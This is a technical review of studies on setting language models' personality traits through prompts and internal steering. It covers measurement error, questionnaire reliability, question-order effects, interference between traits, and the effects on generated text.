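Big5-Scaler, the template of Cho and Cheong, puts the number itself in the prompt, so the recovery error can be calculated directly. Before testing intermediate values, they requested the maximum for one trait at a time from Alpaca 7B and scored it on 1,000 items from the inventory by Jiang and colleagues. These are the mean scores from 1 to 5 with no personality prompt, with a one-line prompt naming the trait, and with the simple version of Big5-Scaler:

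| Trait | No prompt | "You are a/an X person" | Big5-Scaler, 100 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.97 | 3.17 | 4.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.61 | 3.19 | 4.19 |
| Extraversion | 3.89 | 2.85 | 4.37 |
| Agreeableness | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.03 |
| Neuroticism | 3.01 | 2.83 | 2.73 |

The one-line prompt lowered the scores on all five traits it was supposed to raise. It also made the answers less spread out (on extraversion, the standard deviation fell from 1.51 to 1.06), so it may mainly have replaced extreme answers with middling ones. Big5-Scaler lowered neuroticism and raised the other four traits, though none reached the requested 5.00.

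Cho and Cheong suggest that models resist neuroticism because safety training discourages them from expressing anger and distress. This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI also trains its models for safety, yet GPT-4o's median neuroticism reached 4.60 in the adjective experiment. Something about Alpaca or the prompt probably matters more.

In the next experiment, Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 and kept the other four at 50. They tested three open models with the three versions of the template and two inventories, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the 120-item IPIP-NEO-120. Of the 90 Pearson correlations, 74 were above 0.85. Llama 3 8B accounted for 12 of the other 16, including the two lowest. With the simple prompt, its correlation for openness was 0.486 on the BFI and −0.235 on the IPIP-NEO-120. With the specific prompt, its correlation for conscientiousness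 was 0.700 on the BFI and 0.032 on the IPIP-NEO-120.

With so few points, the correlation of −0.235 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49), so it does not show that requesting more openness made the model less open. The high correlations are also imprecise. For ten points, a standard 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.47 to 0.96, so a difference between 0.85 and 0.95 is not enough reason to prefer one prompt over another.

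Cho and Cheong measured recovery error in a separate experiment. For every combination of model, prompt version and number scale, they drew 50 random trait vectors, gave each agent both inventories, and converted all values to a 0–100 scale. The average RMSE ranged from 20.9 to 33.0. The table compares the simple prompt's error with that of a model that always scores 50, assuming whole-number requests with every value equally likely. This benchmark is higher on the coarser scales because the two end values make up a larger share of the possible requests.

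| Scale in the prompt | Always 50 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 25B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| 0 to 25 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| 0 to 50 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 28.5 | 26.9 |

The scores from Microsoft's Phi-4 clearly carried some information about the requested values, especially on the 10-point scale. Llama 3's scores were about as far off as if it had given the same answer whatever values were requested. Across all 36 combinations, including those with longer prompts, only half beat this constant answer, some of them narrowly.

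These errors are surprisingly large given the models' high correlations. With the simple prompt on the 100-point scale, Phi-4's correlations were all above 0.90. If its scores had the right average and spread, a correlation of 0.95 would give an error of about 9 points instead of 26.9. The rest of the error must come from scores being shifted or squeezed together, or from setting all five traits at once. Cho and Cheong do not separate these causes, although the three terms of the error formula would at least show how much is due to shifting and squeezing. A consistent squeeze would be easy to fix. For example, if requesting x gives a score of 50 + 0.3(x − 50), a developer can request 83 to get 60, though no request from 0 to 100 would give a score above 65.

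Every agent completed both inventories, and in all 36 combinations the average error was larger on the IPIP-NEO-120 than on the BFI. For Mistral with the specific prompt on the 25-point scale, the average error was 39.4 on the IPIP-NEO-120 and 25.7 on the BFI. The prompts and requested vectors were identical for both inventories, so a comparison of two steering methods is fair only if both use the same questionnaire.

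The weakest result is for imitating real people. Seventeen graduate students in South Korea completed the IPIP-NEO-120, and Cho and Cheong put the students' scores into Big5-Scaler prompts and tested the resulting agents. The RMSE was about 1.8 for all three models, compared with about 2.0 for random traits. The scale is probably the usual 1 to 5, which the paper does not state, because two independent random whole numbers from 1 to 5 would produce an RMSE of exactly 2.0. If so, an error of 1.8 equals 45 points out of 100, far worse than the 21 to 33 points for random vectors, and the paper does not explain the gap. Giving everyone a 3 on every trait would have done much better, with an RMSE of only about 0.85 if people's scores have the averages calculated by Jiang and colleagues and a standard deviation of 0.7.

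### A test for the Myers-Briggs types

Besta and colleagues requested personality types instead of numerical scores, so their results cannot fully provide either measure. They prompted GPT-4o mini with each of the 16 Myers-Briggs (MBTI) types, then gave it the 16Personalities test, which has 60 items with seven possible answers each.

The scores separated clearly by requested type on every axis except sensing and intuition, where the separation was weaker for some types. Besta and colleagues suggest that this axis is harder to express because it concerns how someone gathers information, and sensing and intuitive people may both use concrete or abstract language depending on the situation. When they repeated the test with prompts that did not name the type, the groups were less distinct but could still be told apart on all four axes.

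Separation is a lower standard than monotonicity over nine levels. Each axis has only two possible requests, so a prompt passes if introverts score higher on introversion than extraverts. A model that gave all introverts 55 and all extraverts 45 would separate them perfectly. Nobody could say whether 55 was too low, because the request "introvert" does not specify a number.

Copying may also explain some of the success, because the test prompt includes the four sample answers that fit the requested type. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because sensing and intuition also had a sample answer but separated less well. To help measure the effect of copying, one agent could get the samples without the personality description, and another could get a description of one type with samples from the opposite type.

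### Whether the items measure one trait

A recovery error is meaningful only if the questionnaire measures something stable in the model. Serapio-García's team checked this before steering the models. They gave each model two Big Five inventories and 11 related questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of biography, instructions and answer format, none of which requested a trait level. In an article by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says the team's method can validate a given AI evaluation and test how well it predicts real behaviour.

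One check was reliability, which here means that items for the same trait rise and fall together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_T²)

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across the prompts, and σ_T² is the variance of the total score. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and α is 0. If they all move together, α approaches 1.

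Another check was whether two inventories agree about the same trait, which is called convergent validity. Scores for different traits should correlate much less, which is called discriminant validity. The table gives the range of α over the five IPIP-NEO traits, followed by the average correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. The averages for different traits use the absolute values of the correlations.

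| Model | α | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Llama 2 13B is a base model, trained only to continue text, while Llama 2-Chat has had further training to follow instructions. Llama 2-Chat was far more reliable, and Serapio-García and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families. Larger models were also more reliable, but only among those trained to follow instructions. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 was as unreliable as the smaller ones.

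Longer questionnaires more easily reach high reliability. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of only 0.10 between items gives an α of about 0.87. GPT-4o's α of 0.97 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.35, so individual items are still rather noisy.

Reliable scores may still fail to distinguish one trait from another. GPT-3.5's items agreed well with one another, but the gap between its correlations for the same trait and for different traits was only 0.28, below the required 0.40. A rise in its extraversion score may therefore partly reflect a general shift towards answers that sound positive. GPT-4o passed this check with a gap of 0.48. Mistral 7B Instruct failed every check in the table but still had a rank correlation of 0.80 when steered on extraversion. Across hundreds of prompts, scores can clearly follow the order of the requested levels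 even when the questionnaire is too unreliable to place a single agent on the scale.

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the trait scores with questionnaires about aggression, mood, values and creativity. In the best-performing models, the correlations resembled those found in people. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores had a correlation of 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement. The team acknowledged that a model could answer questionnaires consistently without behaving accordingly elsewhere, and also scored the traits shown in generated social media posts. These scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with those from the personality inventory.

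### Changing the order of the questions

People's scores on a good inventory should hardly depend on the order of the questions. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true of language models. Its framework, PERSIST, covers more than 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each model completed the BFI and a test of darker traits such as narcissism in 250 random orders, with earlier questions and answers left in the conversation. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause any differences.

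Larger models answered more consistently. But even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, reordering alone produced standard deviations above 0.3 for single questions on the 5-point scale.

The effect of reordering on a trait score depends on whether the changes in individual answers cancel out. The BFI has eight to ten items per trait. If a new order moves each answer independently, averaging nine items reduces a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.3/√9 = 0.10, or 2.5 points out of 100. If it moves all the answers in the same direction, the average moves by the full 0.3, or 7.5 points. Either way, reordering has too small an effect in the largest models to explain recovery errors of 20 to 30 points, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two prompts whose errors differ by three points. Small models vary more.

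A developer can reduce this noise by repeating the test in random orders and averaging the scores. If the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, the average over ten orders has a standard error of about 0.09, or 2.4 points.

The noise also depends on the requested personality. A prompt describing a Buddhist monk made the answers less variable than those of the ordinary assistant, and one describing someone with schizophrenia made them more variable. Noise measured only at the baseline profile therefore can't safely be assumed to apply to every trait vector. An anxious, disorganised character may need more test runs than a calm one.

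These findings are compatible with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported, because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a new question order raises all of a model's extraversion answers by half a point. The answers still move together, so α stays high even though the model's score has changed for no good reason. Serapio-García and colleagues also presented each item in isolation, which rules out order effects. This makes their scores more repeatable but the test less like a real conversation, in which each reply follows earlier ones.

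Letting models reason in writing before each answer made them less consistent, although Tosato and colleagues had expected that it might make them more so. Variability increased with reasoning effort in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more than the versions without it. Perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of the chosen answer, generally fell. The models became more certain of each answer but less consistent between runs because they produced a different justification each time and then chose the answer it supported with high confidence. This experiment allowed some random sampling, since reasoning models perform poorly without it.

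### Familiar questions and copied answers

The items and scoring keys of public inventories are likely to be in the training text of language models. A model that recognises "Am the life of the party" as a positively scored extraversion item can calculate its answer from the requested score. If the request is for 30 out of 100, the matching point on the 1-to-5 scale is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the model answers 2. By treating every item this way, it could get close to the requested score without becoming any quieter in conversation.

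Recovery would be imperfect even in this case. If the model gives every item the nearest whole number, its trait score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the average error over evenly spread requests is 25/√12 ≈ 7.2 points. A very low error on a public inventory would still be suspicious, especially if the individual answers hardly varied.

The wording of a prompt can directly supply the answer to a questionnaire item. For example, the nine-level method uses "talkative" as an adjective for high extraversion, and the BFI includes the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Serapio-García and colleagues measured the effect of their prompts with the IPIP-NEO, whose items are mostly longer phrases. One reason they gave for scoring social media posts was that a model would be less likely to reuse the prompt's adjectives there.

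Rewording the items is a simple test for memorisation. Tosato and colleagues had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each question, and two of the researchers checked the paraphrases. Paraphrasing made the answers significantly more variable than reordering alone in models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. This would fit the idea that large models have memorised more of the original questions, but the study tested only four large models, and they may just be more sensitive to small differences in meaning.

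Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the questionnaires for language models, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, some researchers doubt that human traits apply meaningfully to language models at all, and questions about feelings are especially open to this objection. The adapted questionnaires gave no more stable results than the originals, so unsuitable wording is probably not the main cause of the instability. The models were less certain of their answers to the new items, which may be because they had seen the old ones in training or because the new wording was less natural.

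The safest test would compare unpublished items with public ones under the same trait vectors. If a prompt produces extraversion scores within 10 points of the requested value on the public items but only within 25 on the new ones, the smaller error mostly reflects familiarity with the test. However, psychologists would first have to establish with human participants that the new items measure the intended trait.

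### Ratings and forced choices

Most of these inventories use Likert scales, with ratings from 1 to 5. Reverse-keyed items reveal when a model agrees with everything, but a model can still present itself favourably by agreeing that it is organised and disagreeing that it is messy.

A forced-choice test makes the model pick between statements. If "I keep my promises" and "I make friends easily" sound equally good, the model can't pick the more flattering one, so its choice has to depend on the relative strength of the two traits.

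Forced-choice tests measure the relative strength of traits rather than their level, which is a drawback for trait vectors. Suppose every choice gives a point to one of two traits, each trait appears equally often, and a trait's score is the share of its choices that it wins. Half of all appearances win, so the five scores always average 0.5 and an agent cannot score high on every trait. If the requested vector has an average of m, the recovery error is at least |m − 0.5|, even for a model that behaves exactly as requested. The calm assistant's vector, (0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1), averages 0.5, so a forced-choice test could match it. Njifenjou and colleagues' "good" customer service profile, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), averages 0.8 and would have an error of at least 30 points out of 100.

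Test designers can loosen this limit by pairing statements from opposite ends of traits, or by estimating the levels with a statistical model. Dai and colleagues avoided it by offering four options for the same trait, two high and two low. This preserves the trait's level, but the more flattering option may again be obvious. Ratings seem better for measuring recovery error, with forced choices as a check on whether the model is just giving the answers that sound best.

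### Scores from internal activity

Another way around these problems is to score the model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this activity with the model's activity under prompts for the high and low ends of a trait. The resulting score does not depend on how the model uses a five-point scale, and the model cannot produce it by copying a digit from the prompt.

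The method is partly circular as a check on a trait vector, however, because the high and low prompts define the scale. A steering prompt with similar wording may score well because it produces similar internal activity, whether or not users would notice any difference. Outside researchers can use the method only on models whose internal activity they can access, which rules out most commercial ones. It could still be valuable as an additional measurement, because simple number copying becomes a much less plausible explanation if the internal score and the inventory score both change as requested.

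None of the experiments described here tests how accurately a model released in 2026 follows requested trait levels. The most recent commercial models in the PERSIST stability study are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Tosato and colleagues included only in the reasoning experiment, with 70 runs each instead of 250. Newer models may well use more of the scale, since GPT-4o had a much wider range than GPT-3.5. But many of them reason before they answer, and reasoning made scores less repeatable in the PERSIST study.

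## Setting several traits at once

A prompt that makes an assistant more outgoing may also make it more agreeable or less careful. Such side effects, known as trait interference, determine how far a developer can treat the numbers in a trait vector as separate controls. Most steering experiments have changed one trait and scored only that trait, so they could miss cases where an assistant's extraversion is exactly right but its personality as a whole is wrong.

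### A matrix of side effects

A simple description of a prompted model has two parts, its baseline profile b and a matrix M, which is a square table with one row and one column per trait. The entry M_ij is the change in measured trait i for each extra point requested in trait j. If r lists the changes in the request, the measured scores are

y ≈ b + Mr

The diagonal entries show how much each trait changes when it is the one requested. The other entries are side effects, which would be 0 if the model's traits could be set independently.

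Here is an invented example with two traits, M = [[0.6, 0.2], [0.1, 0.5]]:

| Change in measured trait | Per point of extraversion requested | Per point of agreeableness requested |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Agreeableness | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a developer wants to raise extraversion by 12 points and leave agreeableness unchanged. Looking only at extraversion, they would request 12 / 0.6 = 20 more points of it, which would also raise agreeableness by 2. To get both traits right, they have to solve

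0.6r₁ + 0.2r₂ = 12
0.1r₁ + 0.5r₂ = 0

The solution is r₁ ≈ 21.4 and r₂ ≈ −4.3, so the developer should request about 21.4 more points of extraversion and about 4.3 fewer of agreeableness, even though they want agreeableness to stay the same.

To measure M, a developer can raise the requested level of one trait at a time, score every trait, and divide the changes in score by the size of the step. For the Big Five this takes six tests, including one at the starting point. Cho and Cheong varied one trait at a time but recorded only that trait's score, so their results cover the diagonal of M and none of the side effects. Their 50 random vectors per setting would be enough to estimate the whole matrix by regression, but they report only the average error for those.

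Small steps make the estimate noisy. If each score has a standard error of 2.4 points, a 10-point step gives every entry in M a standard error of √2 × 2.4 / 10 ≈ 0.34, which is larger than either side effect in the example. A 40-point step reduces the standard error to about 0.08, but M then describes an average over a wide range of requests.

### Where the matrix stops working

M approximates the model's behaviour only near the request where it was measured. A developer already requesting an extraversion of 85 can't add 21.4 points on a scale that ends at 100. A prompt with nine adjective levels can't lower agreeableness by 4.3 points either, because the levels are 12.5 points apart.

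The starting prompt also matters. Dai and colleagues found that mentioning a trait at all can cause most of the change in its score, whatever the qualifier. A prompt that requests 50 on every trait may therefore produce quite different scores from a prompt that doesn't mention personality, so the developer should measure b and M from a prompt that already sets all the traits.

The calculation also becomes useless when two requests have nearly the same effect. With M = [[0.6, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], raising the first trait by 12 and keeping the second constant would require changing the requests by +120 and −120. A developer can still use M for small corrections, as long as they test the model after each one and measure M again when the predictions start to fail.

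### All five traits at their extremes

Serapio-García and colleagues ran the largest test of joint control, setting every Big Five trait to its lowest or highest level in the same prompt. They combined the 32 possible profiles with 50 invented biographies, which gave 1,600 prompts and 480,000 answers per model. For each trait, they compared the median score from the 800 prompts requesting the low level with the median from the 800 requesting the high level.

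The table compares the average distance between these two medians with the distance when the prompt set only one trait. The maximum distance is 4 points.

| Model | One trait set | Five traits set | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 | 71% |

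All of these models lost some control over their traits, and the smallest lost most of that control. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set it alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt set all five traits. Extraversion kept much more of its range than the other traits. In GPT-4o mini, the range of extraversion shrank only from 3.59 to 3.42, while the range of agreeableness fell by about half, from 3.10 to 1.59.

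This loss must arise because each trait responds less to its own request when the prompt contains more requests, or because the ends of the questionnaire's scale limit the scores. For example, a score that one request has already raised to 4.8 has little room to rise further, but another request can still lower it. Fixed side effects can't explain the loss, because in both the high and the low group for a given trait, each of the other four traits is high in half the prompts and low in the other half. Those traits therefore add about the same amount to both groups' scores, and this amount cancels in the difference. If M were constant, the ranges in the two columns would be almost the same.

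Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they can attend to more parts of a complex description at once. That fits the ranking in the table, but other differences between the models could also explain it. The experiment used only extreme profiles, so it doesn't show how much control remains for a vector such as (0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1).

Their single-trait experiment had more encouraging results on side effects. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a version of Google's model that was trained for longer, median openness stayed near 3.00 while the prompts changed each of the other traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved the most when the prompts targeted another trait, but always less than when the prompts targeted them directly.

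### Related traits move together

With 16 traits instead of five, some interference is almost inevitable. When Chittem and colleagues used SAC, their prompt with a number and a key, raising warmth lowered reserve and distrust, and raising dutifulness also raised orderliness. Emotional stability and anxiety moved in opposite directions. They found similar patterns in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that the models have learned a coherent structure of personality.

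The pairs make psychological sense, so they are unlikely to be pure noise. But for each requested trait, Chittem and colleagues picked out the two other traits that changed most, and some traits will always top such a list, however small the changes. The warning in their prompt may also have caused some of the shifts. They tested only three of the five levels, so it is unclear whether the related traits change smoothly between those levels.

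Some of the 16 traits are nearly opposites, which limits the combinations a developer can usefully request. Gregariousness and introversion are separate entries in the vector, so a developer could set both to 5, but it is unclear how a model should then behave. Their columns in the matrix point in nearly opposite directions, so no combination of settings can raise both traits by much.

### When joint movement is faithful

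Personality traits are also correlated in people, so a model whose traits can each be changed independently could be less realistic than one in which changing one trait shifts the others somewhat. If two traits have a correlation of 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on one score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on the other. When a model is told only to be extraverted, its other traits could reasonably shift in line with these correlations.

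Correlations between traits in people do not justify side effects on a trait that the vector also sets. If two traits have a correlation of 0.3 and normally distributed scores, about 40% of people are above the median on one and below it on the other. Many real people therefore combine high extraversion with low openness, and a model that raises openness when asked for that combination fails to follow part of the request. Serapio-García and colleagues also point out that the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people, so realism can justify only small side effects between them.

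Much larger ones appeared when Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two open models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, through their internal activity. For each Big Five trait, they found a direction in this activity that separates high from low examples, then steered the model along it both ways while it answered interview questions. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference between upward and downward steering in Llama 3, arranged like M, with one column for each steered trait:

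| Measured trait | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

Steering openness changed extraversion slightly more than it changed openness. The average absolute side effect in the table is 2.18 points, compared with 3.14 for the intended effects. The correlations between traits in humans are too weak to explain side effects this large. They also don't explain why steering openness raised extraversion by 3.00 while steering extraversion raised openness by only 1.88. A correlation is the same in both directions, so traits with a similar spread should affect each other about equally.

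### Forcing the directions apart

This table uses directions that Bhandari and colleagues had made orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The original directions overlapped, so moving along one also moved the model partly along others. Removing the overlap completely still left most of the interference. Averaged over the five steered traits, the largest side effect fell only from 3.08 to 2.86 points in Llama 3 and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral.

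A simplified calculation shows why orthogonal directions can still interfere. Let d_O and d_E be the steering directions for openness and extraversion, and suppose the extraversion of the model's behaviour depends on a weighted sum of its internal activations, with weights w_E. Adding d_O then changes this sum by w_E · d_O. Making the directions orthogonal sets d_E · d_O to zero, but w_E · d_O is guaranteed to be zero as well only if w_E is parallel to d_E.

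Separating the directions also made some replies less fluent. Fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering towards high openness, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering towards low openness. Another method took the traits in sequence and removed from each direction any overlap with the earlier ones. In Llama 3, this reversed the controls for conscientiousness and extraversion. Steering towards high conscientiousness gave scores 3.00 points lower than steering towards low conscientiousness.

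Part of the interference may come from the judge. A rater who finds an answer pleasant might give it high marks for agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness. The judge also seems to have rated all five traits from answers to questions about only the steered one, because the published results for steering openness are all in tenths and those for extraversion all in eighths, matching the ten openness questions and eight extraversion questions in the Big Five Inventory. Answers about art and ideas are a poor basis for judging how organised someone is. Using human raters and a full interview for every condition would help show how much of the interference is real.

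Other researchers report more independence between traits. *PERSONA* (2026) finds that opposite traits have opposite directions, while different personality dimensions are largely independent. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the directions in sequence, so that each accounts for the shifts caused by earlier ones, and reports independent control of all five traits. Part of its evidence is that the directions end up nearly orthogonal, which Bhandari and colleagues found was not enough for independent control. The paper has not yet tested the method on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

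*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a direction for each combination of traits as a whole, then measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain. This avoids assuming that single-trait directions can be added together. Developers who steer with prompts can take the same precaution by testing the complete vector they plan to use instead of relying on separate tests of the five traits.

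### Baseline profiles

Assistants don't start in the middle of the scale. Chittem and colleagues measured three of them without a personality prompt, using statements that the model rated for accuracy. They also used SAC's questions about how strongly the model shows each trait, with answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the score from the statements, then the score from the questions:

| Trait | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
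|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.60 / 3.90 | 4.90 / 3.20 | 4.70 / 3.40 |
| Emotional stability | 4.60 / 3.70 | 4.70 / 3.30 | 5.00 / 4.20 |
| Anxiety | 2.00 / 3.80 | 2.20 / 3.50 | 1.70 / 3.80 |
| Distrust | 2.50 / 4.00 | 1.50 / 3.80 | 2.00 / 3.00 |

On the statements, all three models score as warm, stable and calm, as expected of products designed to help customers. On the questions, GPT-4o scores as slightly more anxious than stable, and Claude's score changes from trusting to suspicious. Each question defines a trait, and the model answers with the number that best represents the trait's intensity, so the answers may describe the trait instead of the model. Either way, b depends on both the model and the test, so a developer can't measure it with one questionnaire and use it with another.

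Chittem and colleagues tried on-or-off prompts, which describe a person high in one trait without setting a level. These prompts lowered the trait they were supposed to raise in 11 of 16 cases for Claude, 10 for Gemini and three for GPT-4o. Claude's warmth fell by 2.60 points. Its baseline warmth of 4.90 could rise by only 0.10, so even a perfect prompt for warmth would show almost no effect, but this limit can't explain why scores fell.

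Across eight traits, including warmth, intellect and assertiveness, Claude's baseline scores ranged from 3.00 to 4.90, but with the prompts they were all between 2.30 and 3.10. Gemini's scores on the same traits also moved towards the middle. This may be because the models began giving the same answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items, in which case the prompts disrupted the test more than they changed the models' personalities.

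### Profiles that are hard to reach

Side effects can put some combinations of traits out of reach even when each trait responds well to its own request. Take the invented matrix from earlier, and suppose that requests of 50 for both traits give scores of 50. These are the scores at the four extremes:

| Extraversion requested | Agreeableness requested | Extraversion measured | Agreeableness measured |
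|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The model can reach an extraversion of 90, but only if its agreeableness is 80. A developer who wants a brash salesman with an extraversion of 80 and an agreeableness of 30 would have to request about 118 and −4, which the scale doesn't allow. If the matrix is still accurate this far from the middle of the scale, no pair of numbers the scale allows will produce that character. A different style of prompt might, because it would have a different matrix.

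The baseline creates a similar problem for single traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered 53 traits in two open models by changing their internal activity. In one model, steering towards "respectful" slightly lowered that trait's score, probably because the model was already about as respectful as it could get. "Hyperbolic" rose by 42 points and "impolite" by 41, so rudeness was among the easiest traits to bring out, at least for someone with access to the model's internals. A third group of traits, which the paper calls policy-constrained, fitted neither pattern.

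### Neuroticism and safety training

Neuroticism is the best-known example of a trait that is hard to induce. Cho and Cheong tried six kinds of prompt to make Alpaca 7B neurotic, but all of them lowered its neuroticism score, from 3.01 with no prompt to between 2.60 and 2.83. They attribute this to safety training.

Their later experiment makes this doubtful as a general rule. When they raised the requested neuroticism step by step in Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-4, the measured scores rose with it in all 18 combinations of model, prompt and questionnaire, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.985. GPT-4o's high neuroticism score also fell only from 4.60 to 4.32 in the joint test by Serapio-García and colleagues. In the single-trait experiment, the high end of openness was at least as hard to reach as the high end of neuroticism in all three OpenAI models, and there is no obvious reason why safety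 training would suppress imagination.

Llama 2-Chat 13B, which Meta trained for safety, had the opposite difficulty and couldn't reach a calm profile. With all five traits set, its median neuroticism was 4.42 when asked for high neuroticism and 3.79 when asked for low.

Alpaca's result may have more to do with its erratic answers, which every prompt made less scattered. Its unprompted neuroticism score of 3.01 could have been an average of high and low answers rather than a moderate level that the prompts then reduced.

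Some evidence points towards training. The same steering method moved neuroticism by 3.1 points in Llama 3 but by at most 0.7 in Ministral, and making the directions orthogonal didn't help. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training and alignment. But the models differ in many other ways, and both had been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

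A direct test would measure one instruction-following model before and after safety training, using the same prompts and questionnaire. If Cho and Cheong are right, the range of neuroticism should shrink while that of a harmless trait such as conscientiousness stays about the same. None of these studies made that comparison. Comparing a base model with its chat version isn't a good substitute, because base models answer questionnaires too unreliably to provide a starting point.

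## Effects on conversation, decisions and safety

Most of the evidence so far comes from a model's answers to questions about itself. Customers never see these answers, so a trait vector is useful only if it also changes what the model writes to them and how it handles their requests. Most experiments with social media posts, support calls, games, to-do lists and exam questions find some effect. Its size depends heavily on the model and the task, and few developers would want some of the largest effects.

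### Traits in posts and stories

In the largest test of written text, Serapio-García and colleagues had Flan-PaLM 540B write 225,000 social media updates, 100 for each of the 2,250 prompts from their single-trait experiment. Apply Magic Sauce, a service that predicts personality from a person's writing, then scored the updates. The rank correlation between the requested trait level and this score was 0.77 for agreeableness, 0.74 for extraversion, 0.72 for neuroticism, 0.68 for conscientiousness and 0.47 for openness. Frequent words included "happy" and "relaxing" under prompts for very low neuroticism, and "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" under prompts for very high neuroticism.

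Openness may have done worse because a short update about someone's weekend gives a writer few chances to show curiosity, or because the software detects openness poorly. The correlations alone can't separate these explanations.

Each score also draws on 100 posts, and a user who reads a single reply gets much less information. For extraversion, a correlation of 0.74 means that the requested level explains about 55% of the variation in the scores. If the other 45% came entirely from random differences between posts, the noise in one post would be 100 times as large as the noise in the average, and the correlation for one post would be

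√(0.55 / (0.55 + 100 × 0.45)) ≈ 0.11.

Some of the noise must have other causes, such as the invented biographies in the prompts, so the true figure is probably between 0.11 and 0.74. A developer who wants users to notice a trait within one or two messages needs a stronger effect than one who cares about the average over thousands of messages.

In these 2023 results, the model's questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the scores from its posts, higher than the 0.38 that earlier research found in people. This comparison favours the model because its prompts covered the whole range from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, while most people score near the middle. A wider spread of scores raises a correlation even if the underlying link is no stronger.

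Besta and colleagues studied longer texts by giving Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 100 story ideas from a Reddit writing forum and having it write as each of the 16 Myers-Briggs (MBTI) types. A language model then rated the stories. Feeling types wrote more emotional and more personal stories than Thinking types, with happier endings. The model's stories were more cohesive than the human-written ones both with and without a personality prompt, so the prompts probably affected the mood of the writing more than its construction.

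### Conversations between two agents

A conversation is harder to control than a post because the other speaker also influences what the model writes. Cho and Cheong used their Big5-Scaler prompts to give pairs of agents random trait vectors, then had them talk for 20 turns about subjects such as travel, friends or anxiety. Three other language models read each conversation and judged which agent had more of each trait, or whether the two were similar. These judges scored between 35.4 and 47.4, depending on the judge and the model used for the agents. Cho and Cheong compare this with 33.3 for random guessing and conclude that the prompts reliably produce distinguishable personalities.

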